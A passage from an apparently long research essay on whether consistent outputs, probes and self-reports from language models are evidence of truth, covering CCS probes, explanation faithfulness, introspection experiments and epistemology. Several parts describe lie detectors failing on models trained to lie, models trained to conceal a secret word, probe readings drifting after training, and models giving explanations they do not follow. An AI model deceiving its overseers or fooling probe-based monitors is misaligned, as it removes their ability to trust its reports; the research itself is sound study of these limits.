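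The 50 CCS probes in that test differed only in their starting values, and some found the added word while others did not, so comparing them would have shown that something was wrong. In the next experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again assigned at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. This time the results did not split by starting value, so retraining the probe with another seed would not have revealed the problem.

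A different method would not have helped much either. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most and does not use consistency, yet its predictions matched those of CCS more often than their accuracies would explain. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Emmons that PCA was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. CCS's accuracy probably came mostly from the pairs of texts, with little added by the consistency condition.

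Levinstein and Herrmann got a similar result without adding anything to the prompts. They trained CCS on plain statements and their negations. The loss fell as low as 0.003, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers they tested, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.97 or more and negated ones 0.04 or less, so it had learned to detect negation. Subtracting each group's average activation was supposed to prevent this. In the third layer, the probe found some other feature that was no more closely related to truth.

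They also argue that no consistency condition can isolate truth. For example, the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always one. Requiring features to obey the other laws of probability would rule out some of them, but many would remain.

Burns had suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because a model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of those sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as the model's own knowledge. If they are right, finding additional consistent features would not get researchers much closer to identifying the one that represents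 that knowledge.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method. Subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference within the pairs, and the next most prominent may still not be knowledge. The paper proposes sorting the pairs into clusters and normalising each one separately. This should help with "Banana" and "Shed", which form two obvious clusters, but it does not distinguish what the model knows from its representation of someone else's beliefs.

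### Why models might represent truth

A model learns to predict text, much of which is false, so it isn't obvious why its activations should separate true statements from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose that false statements tend to appear near other false statements, which they call the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*. If a page claims that the moon landing was a hoax, a model can predict the rest better by allowing that it may also claim that the earth is flat.

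They looked for this pattern in news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were labeled false. Two events from the same article were both labeled false 0.09% of the time, twice the rate expected if the labels were independent. This is only indirect support, because a "false" label means that the article presents the event as not having happened, and the article may be correct.

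The researchers also trained very small models on sequences of two statements, such as a country with its capital followed by a person with their nationality. In each sequence, either both statements were correct or both had random endings. Suppose 80% of the sequences are correct. A model that ignores the first statement can give the correct ending of the second a probability of only about 80%, while one that checks the first statement can raise this to nearly 100% when it is correct and lower it to nearly zero when it is not.

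In one experiment, the model memorised individual facts within about 1,000 training batches, but a direction that separated true from false statements appeared suddenly after about 7,500. An analysis of a simplified version suggests how the separation works. After "The capital of France is", the model already predicts "Paris". The prediction and the next word partly cancel in the activation if that word is "Paris", but not if it is "Rome", so the activation is smaller after the true statement. The model then rescales its activations to a standard size, which lets a simple probe separate the two cases and makes the model more confident after a true statement.

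In this account, "true" means consistent with what the training text usually said. If most websites wrongly named aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal, a probe that read this direction would probably mark the claim as true, and the model would make the same mistake when asked directly. The probe and the answer would then agree because both reflected the same error in the training text.

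The hypothesis might also explain why models become less willing to accept true statements after reading made-up ones. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) put 100 statements about made-up things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates," before a true statement and asked models whether the true one was correct. Models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted without the made-up ones. Statements from familiar fiction, such as one about the location of Bikini Bottom, generally had less effect.

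### Typos, translations and new layers

If a probe fails on reworded statements, the problem may be the probe or the activations. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by training a new probe for each version of the text. A probe trained and tested on misspelt statements can adapt to the misspellings, so if it still does badly, true and false misspelt statements are harder to tell apart in the activations it uses.

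They introduced typos and stray punctuation, reordered the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and negated them. They then measured how unfamiliar each version was by its *perplexity*, which is higher when a model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20.

On plain true-or-false statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96, but this fell as the statements became less familiar. The same happened with other datasets and models, and the fall was about as steep for exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their usual form. Translating the statements lowered AUROC more than the perplexity of the translations would predict. AUROC fell less for some subjects, such as marketing and sociology, than for others, such as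 world history.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is shallow and tied to familiar phrasing. But some of the decline may occur simply because a badly misspelt name no longer identifies anyone. The decline was steeper for Llama 3.1 70B than for smaller versions when the researchers used probes, but slightly less steep when they asked the model whether each statement was true.

Negation had almost no effect on a newly trained probe for Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed because of what they had learned, and that the activations may still have separated true negated statements from false ones. The accuracy of their probes also supports this. Reversing every output of a probe that is right 37% of the time would make it right 63% of the time, so its outputs were still related to truth.

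In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's activations move when a question's wording, format, context or language changes. They used 4,411 factual and mathematical questions and recorded the activation just before the model answered. Most of the movement was common to all the questions, since a single rotation, scaling and shift for each kind of change removed 93% to 96% of the squared distance. A probe trained on the original wording could therefore misclassify most of the reworded questions, and applying the same correction to all of them might fix this.

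They scored the remaining movement of each question as

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{1 + d}$$

where $d$ is the distance moved, divided by the typical distance between two different questions of the same kind. A score of 0.5 means that rewording moved the activation as far as changing the question typically would, though not necessarily in the direction of another question. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.41 on factual questions, which corresponds to a $d$ of about 1.4.

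Among questions this model first answered correctly, those with more stable activations stayed correct in 83.8% of later tests, compared with 66.3% for those with less stable activations. If the two groups were the same size, high stability would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, similar to the 1.5 for consistent answers to reworded finance questions. However, the 1.7 ratio applies only to whether a correct answer stays correct. The comparison leaves out questions the model first got wrong, so it doesn't show whether wrong answers are just as stable.

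A comparison between models suggests that a model can be more stable than another and still be much less accurate. On mathematics, Gemma-3 1B had a stability score of 0.68 and answered 2% of the problems correctly, while Qwen2.5 32B had a score of 0.57 and answered 76% correctly.

Shi and colleagues also tested which layers hold the answer. They took the activation from the original question and inserted it while the model processed a reworded version. Just before the middle of the network, this restored the correct answer 38% of the time, but an activation from a different question of the same type did so 36% of the time. In the final quarter of the layers, the original question's activation restored it 87% of the time and the other question's 7%. At this token, the earlier layers held little information specific to the question, so agreement between two earlier layers would be poor evidence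 about the answer.

Adjacent layers are not independent, because each layer adds its result to the activation it receives. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) therefore train a probe on each of the middle layers and use labelled claims to learn how much weight to give each layer, instead of counting the layers as separate votes. The method had the best average results in their tests on nine datasets. They left out the final third of the layers. Shi and colleagues found the clearest answers there, but they looked at the moment before an answer, while these probes read complete claims. The best layer depends on the task, so a probe's failure at one layer is weak evidence about the rest of the model.

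### When the model changes and the probe does not

Further training can also make a probe fail. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and a model represents true statements as $(1, 0)$ and false ones as $(-1, 0)$. A probe that reads the first number separates them perfectly. After more training, the model might represent them as $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. The old probe would then read 0 in both cases and do no better than chance, but a new probe that reads the second number would separate them perfectly. If the model had instead moved both to $(0, 0)$, no probe could separate them.

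Dingeto observed both kinds of failure in small models trained on invented stories. The probes identified details such as a character's name or an object, rather than truth. Their accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Probes also failed when Dingeto moved them between models that had started from different random weights, since nothing makes two such models store a detail in the same direction.

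The information was still in the activations. Dingeto ran the same texts through both versions of the model and fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) from one set of activations to the other. Fitting the map required no labels, and it restored the probe's accuracy in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Dingeto cites a 2026 study in which Duan found the same drift, and repaired it without labels, in models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

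In another experiment, Dingeto trained a model to make its activations more like the reconstructions that a natural language autoencoder produced from its descriptions of them. This time newly trained probes lost accuracy too, although the model predicted text as well as before. In a third experiment, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, to keep 64 chosen words easy for a probe to read. After ordinary training resumed, a new probe's accuracy at identifying the words fell from 99% to 32% within 250 steps and to 17% after 2,000.

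Even if a new probe fails, the model may still represent the information. These probes were linear, and a more complex probe, or one at another layer or token, might have succeeded. But if an old probe fails and a new or realigned one works, the problem was the old probe. Anyone monitoring a model with probes would therefore need to recalibrate them after further training. Otherwise, a change in the readings could be mistaken for a change in what the model represents.

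### Stable probes and hidden beliefs

A probe could pass all these tests and still not detect truth. It might instead detect whether a claim is widely believed, which doesn't change when the claim is paraphrased or translated. Such a probe could classify every version of a claim the same way, and could still do so after retraining with a new seed. Researchers could expose it by testing it on popular misconceptions, but they would already have to know that those claims were false, so they could not run this test on claims whose truth nobody knows.

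The difficulty is greater in testing what a model believes, because its statements may conflict with its own representation of the facts. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested two kinds of probe and two other lie detectors on 31 open models that prompts had led to lie. All four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tried them on 13 models that had learned to lie through training, after using the models' written reasoning to check their hidden beliefs. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply. Only a judge that read the reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 82%, partly because the check favoured models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

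## Models' explanations and reports about themselves

Asking a model is the easiest way to find out why it gave an answer or what state it is in, but agreement among its replies is harder to interpret than agreement about ordinary facts. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and ten resampled explanations all mention the applicant's low income. Income may have caused the rejection. But the model has also learned from its training text that banks often reject people with low incomes, so it might give the same explanation if the applicant's postcode had been the cause.

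### Three sources of a stable report

A model's report about itself can be stable because the model has some access to the state it describes, or because it learned a description of itself in training. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because its developers trained it to, without examining its own architecture. A report can also be stable because the model applies a plausible theory of how people or language models behave. People do this too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes classic experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

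| Source of the report | Resampling or rewording the question | Changing the state but not the text | Asking another model about the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the state | Same report, if the state stays the same | Report changes | The other model does worse |
| Learned self-description | Same report, if the wording calls up the same description | Report stays the same | Depends on whether it learned the same description |
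| Plausible theory | Same report, if one theory is clearly the most plausible | Report stays the same | The other model does about as well |

Resampling the answer or rewording the question cannot distinguish these three sources, because each can produce agreement. Disagreement is ambiguous too, because asking a new question can change the state the model is reporting. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, cites a study by Martorell and Bianchi in which asking a model to rate its state shifted that state.

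Comparisons with other models have given mixed results. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and these models did better than other models trained on records of the same behaviour. Song and others (2025) found no such advantage when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

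### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

An explanation is *faithful* if it states what produced the model's answer. Researchers usually test this by editing the model's input or its written reasoning and watching its output. They may insert a word that changes the answer and check whether the explanation mentions that word, or add a mistake to the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. They consider consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. One part of a network could produce the answer while another produced a matching explanation, and comparing the outputs would not reveal this.

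They ran the existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. Scores varied widely between tests. On e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 2 7B passed 65% of the time when the test inserted words, 58% when it added mistakes to the reasoning, and 1% when it suggested an answer to the model. GPT-2, a much weaker model, hardly changed its answers in response to any of the edits, so it scored 100% on the two tests that required the answer to stay the same and 0% on the three that required it to change.

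Part of this spread is expected, since some tests examine explanations written after the answer and others examine reasoning written before it. Because the tests disagree, passing a faithfulness test is not very informative unless one knows which test it was. The disagreement doesn't prove, though, that every test fails to detect unfaithful explanations.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares the parts of the input that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation. It estimates each input token's influence by hiding different sets of tokens and averaging how much the token's presence changes the model's probabilities. If $a_j$ is token $j$'s share of the influence on the answer and $e_j$ its share of the influence on the explanation, the score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

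$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

Suppose three words have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the answer. The score is 1 if their shares for the explanation are the same, and 0.46 if those shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The models scored much lower. On e-SNLI, the best average for explanations written after the answer was 0.18, and several averages were negative.

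CC-SHAP is closer to the model's workings than a comparison of outputs, but Parcalabescu and Frank accept that it also measures self-consistency. It also ignores what the explanation means. A model whose answer and explanation both depend on the word "income" would score well even if it treated the applicant's income as too low but wrote that it was too high.

### Changing what the explanation mentions or omits

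A *counterfactual test* involves changing one factor in the input and checking whether the answer changes. If an explanation cites a patient's age but changing the age makes no difference, age may not have mattered, although another factor could have been enough to produce the same answer. An explanation that doesn't mention age has left out something important if changing the age reverses the answer.

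Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, give an example of an explanation leaving out a word that changed the answer. Qwen2.5-72B judged whether a description of a man sweeping the ground and a person entering a building implied that the man was outdoors. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2%, which rose to 93.8% when the researchers inserted "greyish" before "building". The model then explained that sweeping the ground implied being outdoors, and did not mention "greyish". This explanation sounds reasonable, and the model might well repeat it, but it does not account for the change, because the man was sweeping the ground in the first version too.

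A model could pass the simplest version of this test by copying the whole input into every explanation. The *correlational counterfactual test* prevents this by checking whether explanations mention influential words more often than uninfluential ones. Let $T$ be the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention, $F$ the share of uninfluential ones they mention, and $k$ the number of influential insertions for each uninfluential one. In its simplest form the correlation is

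$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(T-F)}{\sqrt{(kT+F)\,\bigl(k(1-T)+(1-F)\bigr)}}$$

A model that copies everything has $T = F = 1$, so the correlation is undefined and the model gets no credit. With $T = 0.8$ and $F = 0.2$, the score is 0.6 if half the insertions are influential, but 0.17 if only 1.4% are, as with this Qwen model on one dataset. Siegel and colleagues therefore also used a measure that does not depend on this proportion. It uses explanations of different lengths to measure how well mentions separate influential from uninfluential words.

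Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that larger models within a family generally gave more faithful explanations. Parcalabescu and Frank, who tested far fewer models, had seen no trend with size. They had also praised the use of token probabilities in an earlier version of the correlational test. Siegel and colleagues found that the simple version, which needs only the text, explained 92% of the variation in the original's scores, so the probabilities added little. They warn that their common-sense questions gave models no incentive to hide how they reached their answers.

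### Predicting the next answer from the explanation

An explanation should also help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, called this *counterfactual simulatability*. In their study, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, then answered that it was not hard to find pork belly there.

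On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, predictions of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers based on the models' explanations were right 77% to 84% of the time. How convincing people found an explanation had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how well it predicted the model's answers, so it is risky to choose between explanations by how sensible they sound.

These percentages do not show how much the explanations helped, since people could have guessed some answers without them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five other models predict a model's answers with and without its explanation. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

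$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in at most two respects. They measured gain as the share of errors removed, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% is a gain of 30%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across models. The average gain was lowest for moral dilemmas (6%) and highest for predicting diabetes (43%). *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested people as well as models and also reported positive results.

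Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The next table shows results averaged over the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
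| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better than another model's, which suggests that models have some access to how they decide. But another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the benefit could come from a plausible theory of why any model would give that answer. A reasoning model can also read its own reasoning before it explains itself, which may account for part of the remaining advantage. The Gemma models, which do not reason first, had the smallest advantage.

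Between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and also did not follow its stated principle, so agreement between the two models would have made a false explanation look better supported.

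Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only some of these failures. A predictor that always predicted Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from the model's explanations.

Mayne and colleagues used one explanation per case, so they did not test whether explanations that recur across resamples predict behaviour better. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that evaluations should account for variation between runs and not treat a single run as definitive. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests explanations more directly. The model proposes a change to the input that should reverse its own answer, and the researchers try it.

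### Planting a thought

A report about an internal state is easier to check if the researcher put the state there. Lindsey did this with *concept injection*. Lindsey found a pattern for "bread", for example, by recording a Claude model's activations as it read "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. Adding this pattern to the activations during a different conversation makes the model process the concept even though the text never mentions it.

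Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the injected concept, and then named the concept. Without the requirement on order, the model could have inferred the injection from its own text, for example after writing about bread for no apparent reason.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%. A successful report therefore has a likelihood ratio of at least about 7. A denial is much weaker evidence that there was no injection, because the model usually failed to report an injection when there was one. In one failure, after the concept "ocean" was injected, the model denied detecting anything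 and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

The injection might have made the model more likely to answer yes to any question, so Lindsey injected the same concepts before unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. Lindsey still regards most of the detail in the reports as unverified. For instance, the model may have invented its description of an injected pattern as "overly intense".

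Success also depended on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested the model had noticed the injected concept.

### Apples and other objections

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. Qwen3-235B detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, and identified the injected concept in at most 14%. When it named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong guess was also "apple". Someone who asked either model repeatedly, or compared the two, could find strong agreement on a concept that nobody had injected.

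Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is odd without being able to identify it. In their controls, they also found a stronger bias toward answering yes than Lindsey did. At one setting, injections led Qwen in 29% of trials to claim that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes more often when asked about injected thoughts, so the bias does not explain the whole effect.

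In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), models detected injections without false alarms under several wordings of the question, including one that understated how common injections were. Other wordings increased false alarms and reduced detection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a document in favour of introspection helped Qwen-32B but reduced Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

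Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They added trials with strange prompts, such as an instruction to be obsessed with a certain concept, without changing the activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B often reported injected thoughts in these trials. Even when given a third option for altered text, the models couldn't reliably distinguish it from altered activations. So they may detect anything unusual without having any special ability to inspect their own states.

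Singh and colleagues call a report introspective only if there is evidence that a separate process monitors the model's other computations. A user who only wants to know whether to believe a report can accept weaker evidence. A model that detects any irregularity can give useful evidence that something is wrong, even if it misidentifies the cause. Singh and colleagues' results count against the more specific claim that someone has altered the model's activations.

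Even an accurate report may depend on very simple information. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one had been altered. Early in training, a probe could identify the sentence 98% of the time, while the model did no better than chance. By the end of its basic training, the model was right 90% of the time. But a probe could identify the sentence better than chance even in a network with random weights, so the task may require only detecting an obvious trace of the alteration. Success at it does not show that the model could explain its reasoning.

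### Seventeen thousand identical denials

Ferrara's study shows that agreement between reports can be weak evidence when the reports do not depend on the state they describe. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a pattern in several models' activations that separated descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other sensations. While models worked on neutral tasks, Ferrara added this pattern, a pattern for sadness or fear, or a random direction to their activations, then asked them whether anything had changed.

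Qwen2.5-32B gave the same answer, that nothing had changed, in all 17,640 reports, across three wordings, four strengths of the added pattern, and trials with no added pattern. This agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 because the model gave that answer whether or not Ferrara had changed its activations.

The added pattern was strong enough to affect the model's choices. When the model had to choose between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs at least 80% of the time under the pain pattern and at most 29% of the time under the sadness pattern. A probe could also identify which pattern Ferrara had added. After extra training, two smaller models reported the right pattern on every new task, so the information was available to them, but they had not been using it in their reports before the training.

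Keeping the pattern active while the model answered made little difference. At about the strength used in the original work, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), an earlier study, also found that eight open models reported other changes to their activations no better than chance. Results for small models are more positive on other tasks. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports reliable introspection in models with as few as two to three billion parameters.

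"Pain" may not be the best name for the state Ferrara planted. The pattern made models write words such as "guilty" and "worthless", but none of 160 short texts contained words for physical pain. That could explain why the models did not choose the label "pain", but not why Qwen2.5-32B never reported any change.

### Preferences and experiences

Researchers cannot be sure they have planted a preference or an experience in a model, so they have less to compare its reports of these states with. In a 2023 paper on moral status, Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed training models to answer questions about themselves that have known answers, while limiting any training that rewards particular claims about experience. Once a model had demonstrated some accuracy about itself, researchers would ask it about states that nobody can check. Perez and Long treat consistency across contexts and between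 similar models as one sign that the training has worked, along with confidence, resistance to pressure and supporting evidence from the model's internals.

Long now directs Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. *Not a Self-Report* (Parker, 2026) discusses a 2025 post in which Eleos called self-reports insufficient evidence of such interests and explained why it had still interviewed Claude Opus 4 before the model's release. Eleos argues that no known mechanism makes these reports reliable, and that even a model capable of introspection might produce a particular report without introspecting.

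Researchers can still check some claims from interviews against behaviour. According to a summary titled *Eleos AI Research*, a later assessment of Claude Mythos Preview found that the model's stated task preferences were largely consistent but only weakly predicted what it did. The differences between its statements and its behaviour followed reliable patterns. The model also consistently asked for lasting memory and more knowledge about itself, but there is no comparable choice that would show whether it wants them.

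People who treat convergent reports as some evidence can cite concept injection, which shows that a model's reports sometimes depend on its internal states. They can also point out that models explain their own decisions slightly better than other models can. If a model can report other states correctly, it would be odd to give all its reports about preferences no weight. A claim that stays the same under rewording, pressure and a change of topic has also passed tests that a casually invented claim would often fail.

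Those who attribute the reports to training can explain the same stability without assuming any inner state. Models learn from a lot of human writing about feelings, and developers then train them to speak about themselves in a certain way. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, notes that a convincing report can come from memorised text. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter's *Stated values revealed habits* adds that models may say what pleases users or what they expect a test to reward. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), misleading examples in the prompt moved three open models' reports about emotion-like states towards the answers in those examples.

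The two sides disagree about how often a model without the state would give the same report. Lindsey could measure this for injected thoughts by leaving out the injection. The same comparison isn't yet possible for a model that says it enjoys poetry, because nobody can remove only the enjoyment. Agreement between different companies' models doesn't settle the question either, since their training text overlaps.

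Training can produce stable denials as well as stable claims. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the internal direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma 3 27B raised its detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Some of the earlier denials had therefore hidden a real ability. Ferrara also removed the trained habit of denying feelings from Qwen models, but their answers shifted towards another unemotional option on the list, even when Ferrara had added nothing.

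## Tests in which the truth changes

Ferrara could dismiss Qwen2.5-32B's 17,640 identical denials because the experiment had changed the model's activations in only some trials. Someone who had only repeated the question would have seen perfect agreement and no sign of a problem.

An agreement test changes the context but not the fact, so a true claim should stay the same. A second test changes the fact, and an informative claim should change with it. A thermometer stuck at 20°C reads correctly all day in a room kept at 20°C, and the fault shows only when the room's temperature changes. The likelihood ratio compares how often the model makes a claim when it is true, which can be measured by repeating the agreement test on a true claim, with how often the model makes it when it is false, which can be measured by changing the fact.

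### Sensitivity and safety

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1981) made the second half of the test a condition for knowledge. On his view, someone knows a claim only if they would not believe it if it were false. Philosophers call this condition *sensitivity*. A rival condition, *safety*, requires the belief to be true in all nearby situations in which the person holds it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Analysis of Knowledge*).

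A report or belief can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. Suppose a model reads scans of healthy young people and reports "no tumour" every time. Its reports are safe if none of these people could easily have had a tumour, but they are not sensitive, because it would give the same report for a scan that showed a tumour. *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Alvin Goldman's example of a belief that is sensitive but not safe. Mary believes the reading on an unreliable thermometer, which happens to be correct. In the nearest situation where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief is sensitive. It is not safe, because in other nearby situations she would have trusted a wrong reading.

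Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge. The requirement implies that a person can know he has hands without knowing that he is not a handless victim deceived by a demon, since such a victim would also believe he had hands. This objection does not affect sensitivity as a test of evidence. If a model would make a report whether or not it was true, the report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence for its own truth even if it is true.

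Agreement requires only that a claim be the same in each nearby case, so it is weaker than safety, which requires the claim to be true in each of them.

Nozick also saw that changing a fact can change how someone forms a belief about it. In his example, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would believe he was well either way. Nozick therefore held the method fixed and asked what she would believe if he were ill and she looked at him. Researchers likewise need to keep the model, the prompt and the sampling settings the same when they change the fact.

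No experiment can make 42 × 17 equal anything but 714, so Nozick's condition does not apply to arithmetic. Yet someone who tossed a coin to choose between that equation and a false one would be right only by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some versions of safety handle this case by also counting errors about neighbouring claims. The practical equivalent is to ask the model a similar question with a different answer. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. If it also answered 2 for "DEEDSEEK", which has two, that answer would be correct but poor evidence that the model can count.

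### Words that come up for every model

If a model makes the same claim about every input, that claim passes any test of agreement. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found examples of this in models trained to conceal a word. They used 20 secret words and four open models. For each word, they subtracted the original model's activation from the retrained model's and had a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describe the difference.

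Blasi Núñez and colleagues then checked how often the descriptions for one model named the other models' words. Most words came up much more often for the model that was concealing them. The main exception was "book", which came up often for every model, as "song" did to a lesser extent. An auditor who examined only the model concealing "book" would have seen the word recur and correctly concluded that it was the secret. But an auditor who examined only the model concealing "leaf" could also have concluded that the secret was "book". They therefore recommend comparing a model's descriptions with those for other retrained models before interpreting them.

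Claims that recur in nearly every description can also distract from more informative ones. In another test, an AI agent read descriptions of three models, each trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports, and tried to identify what the training had changed. Nearly every description began with a label for the genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone", but only some mentioned the subject of the training. The agent took the labels to be the main finding. Its reports averaged 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models and 3.55 for one using another method of reading activation differences. Descriptions of an unrelated model would probably have shown that the labels appeared regardless of the training.

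The same study used 20 different prompts, but some of the activations came from tokens before the prompt, such as the standard instruction that the model is a helpful assistant. Later text cannot affect an activation, so each of those tokens had the same activation with all 20 prompts. Twenty matching descriptions at one of those tokens would just be 20 samples for the same input.

### Agreement between similar and different methods

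Psychologists faced a similar problem with personality tests. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) wrote that agreement between very similar methods shows *reliability*, while agreement between very different methods shows *validity*, meaning that the tests measure what they are supposed to. They saw reliability and validity as ends of a continuum, because methods can be more or less independent.

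Resampling mainly tests reliability. Rewording the question tests validity a little more, and asking another company's model tests it more still, though the two models' training text overlaps. Looking up the answer in a trustworthy record tests validity almost entirely.

Campbell and Fiske also required that measurements of different things not agree too closely. They called this discriminant validation, which is meant to detect scores that come from the method instead of the trait. They reanalysed a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates on courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits.

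| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same trait, classmates' ratings only (reliability) | 0.74 to 0.89 |
| Different traits, both rated by classmates | 0.63 to 0.78 |
| Same trait, ratings against word-association test | 0.10 to 0.16 |

The classmates' ratings were reliable, but a child they rated as honest was also likely to get high ratings for poise. Ratings of different traits agreed with one another far more than they agreed with the word-association test of the same trait. The ratings may have reflected little more than a general impression of each child, although the word-association test was unreliable, which could explain some of the poor agreement.

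A developer can run the same check on a model that judges essays. If its accuracy and originality scores agree almost as closely as two sets of accuracy scores do, the model is probably not measuring two different qualities, a problem that repeating the scores would not reveal.

Even this design is seldom conclusive, because different methods may share some errors. Campbell and Fiske thought that in practice one could perhaps hope only for evidence of relative validity, meaning that two methods agree more about the same trait than about different traits.

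### When different sources add less

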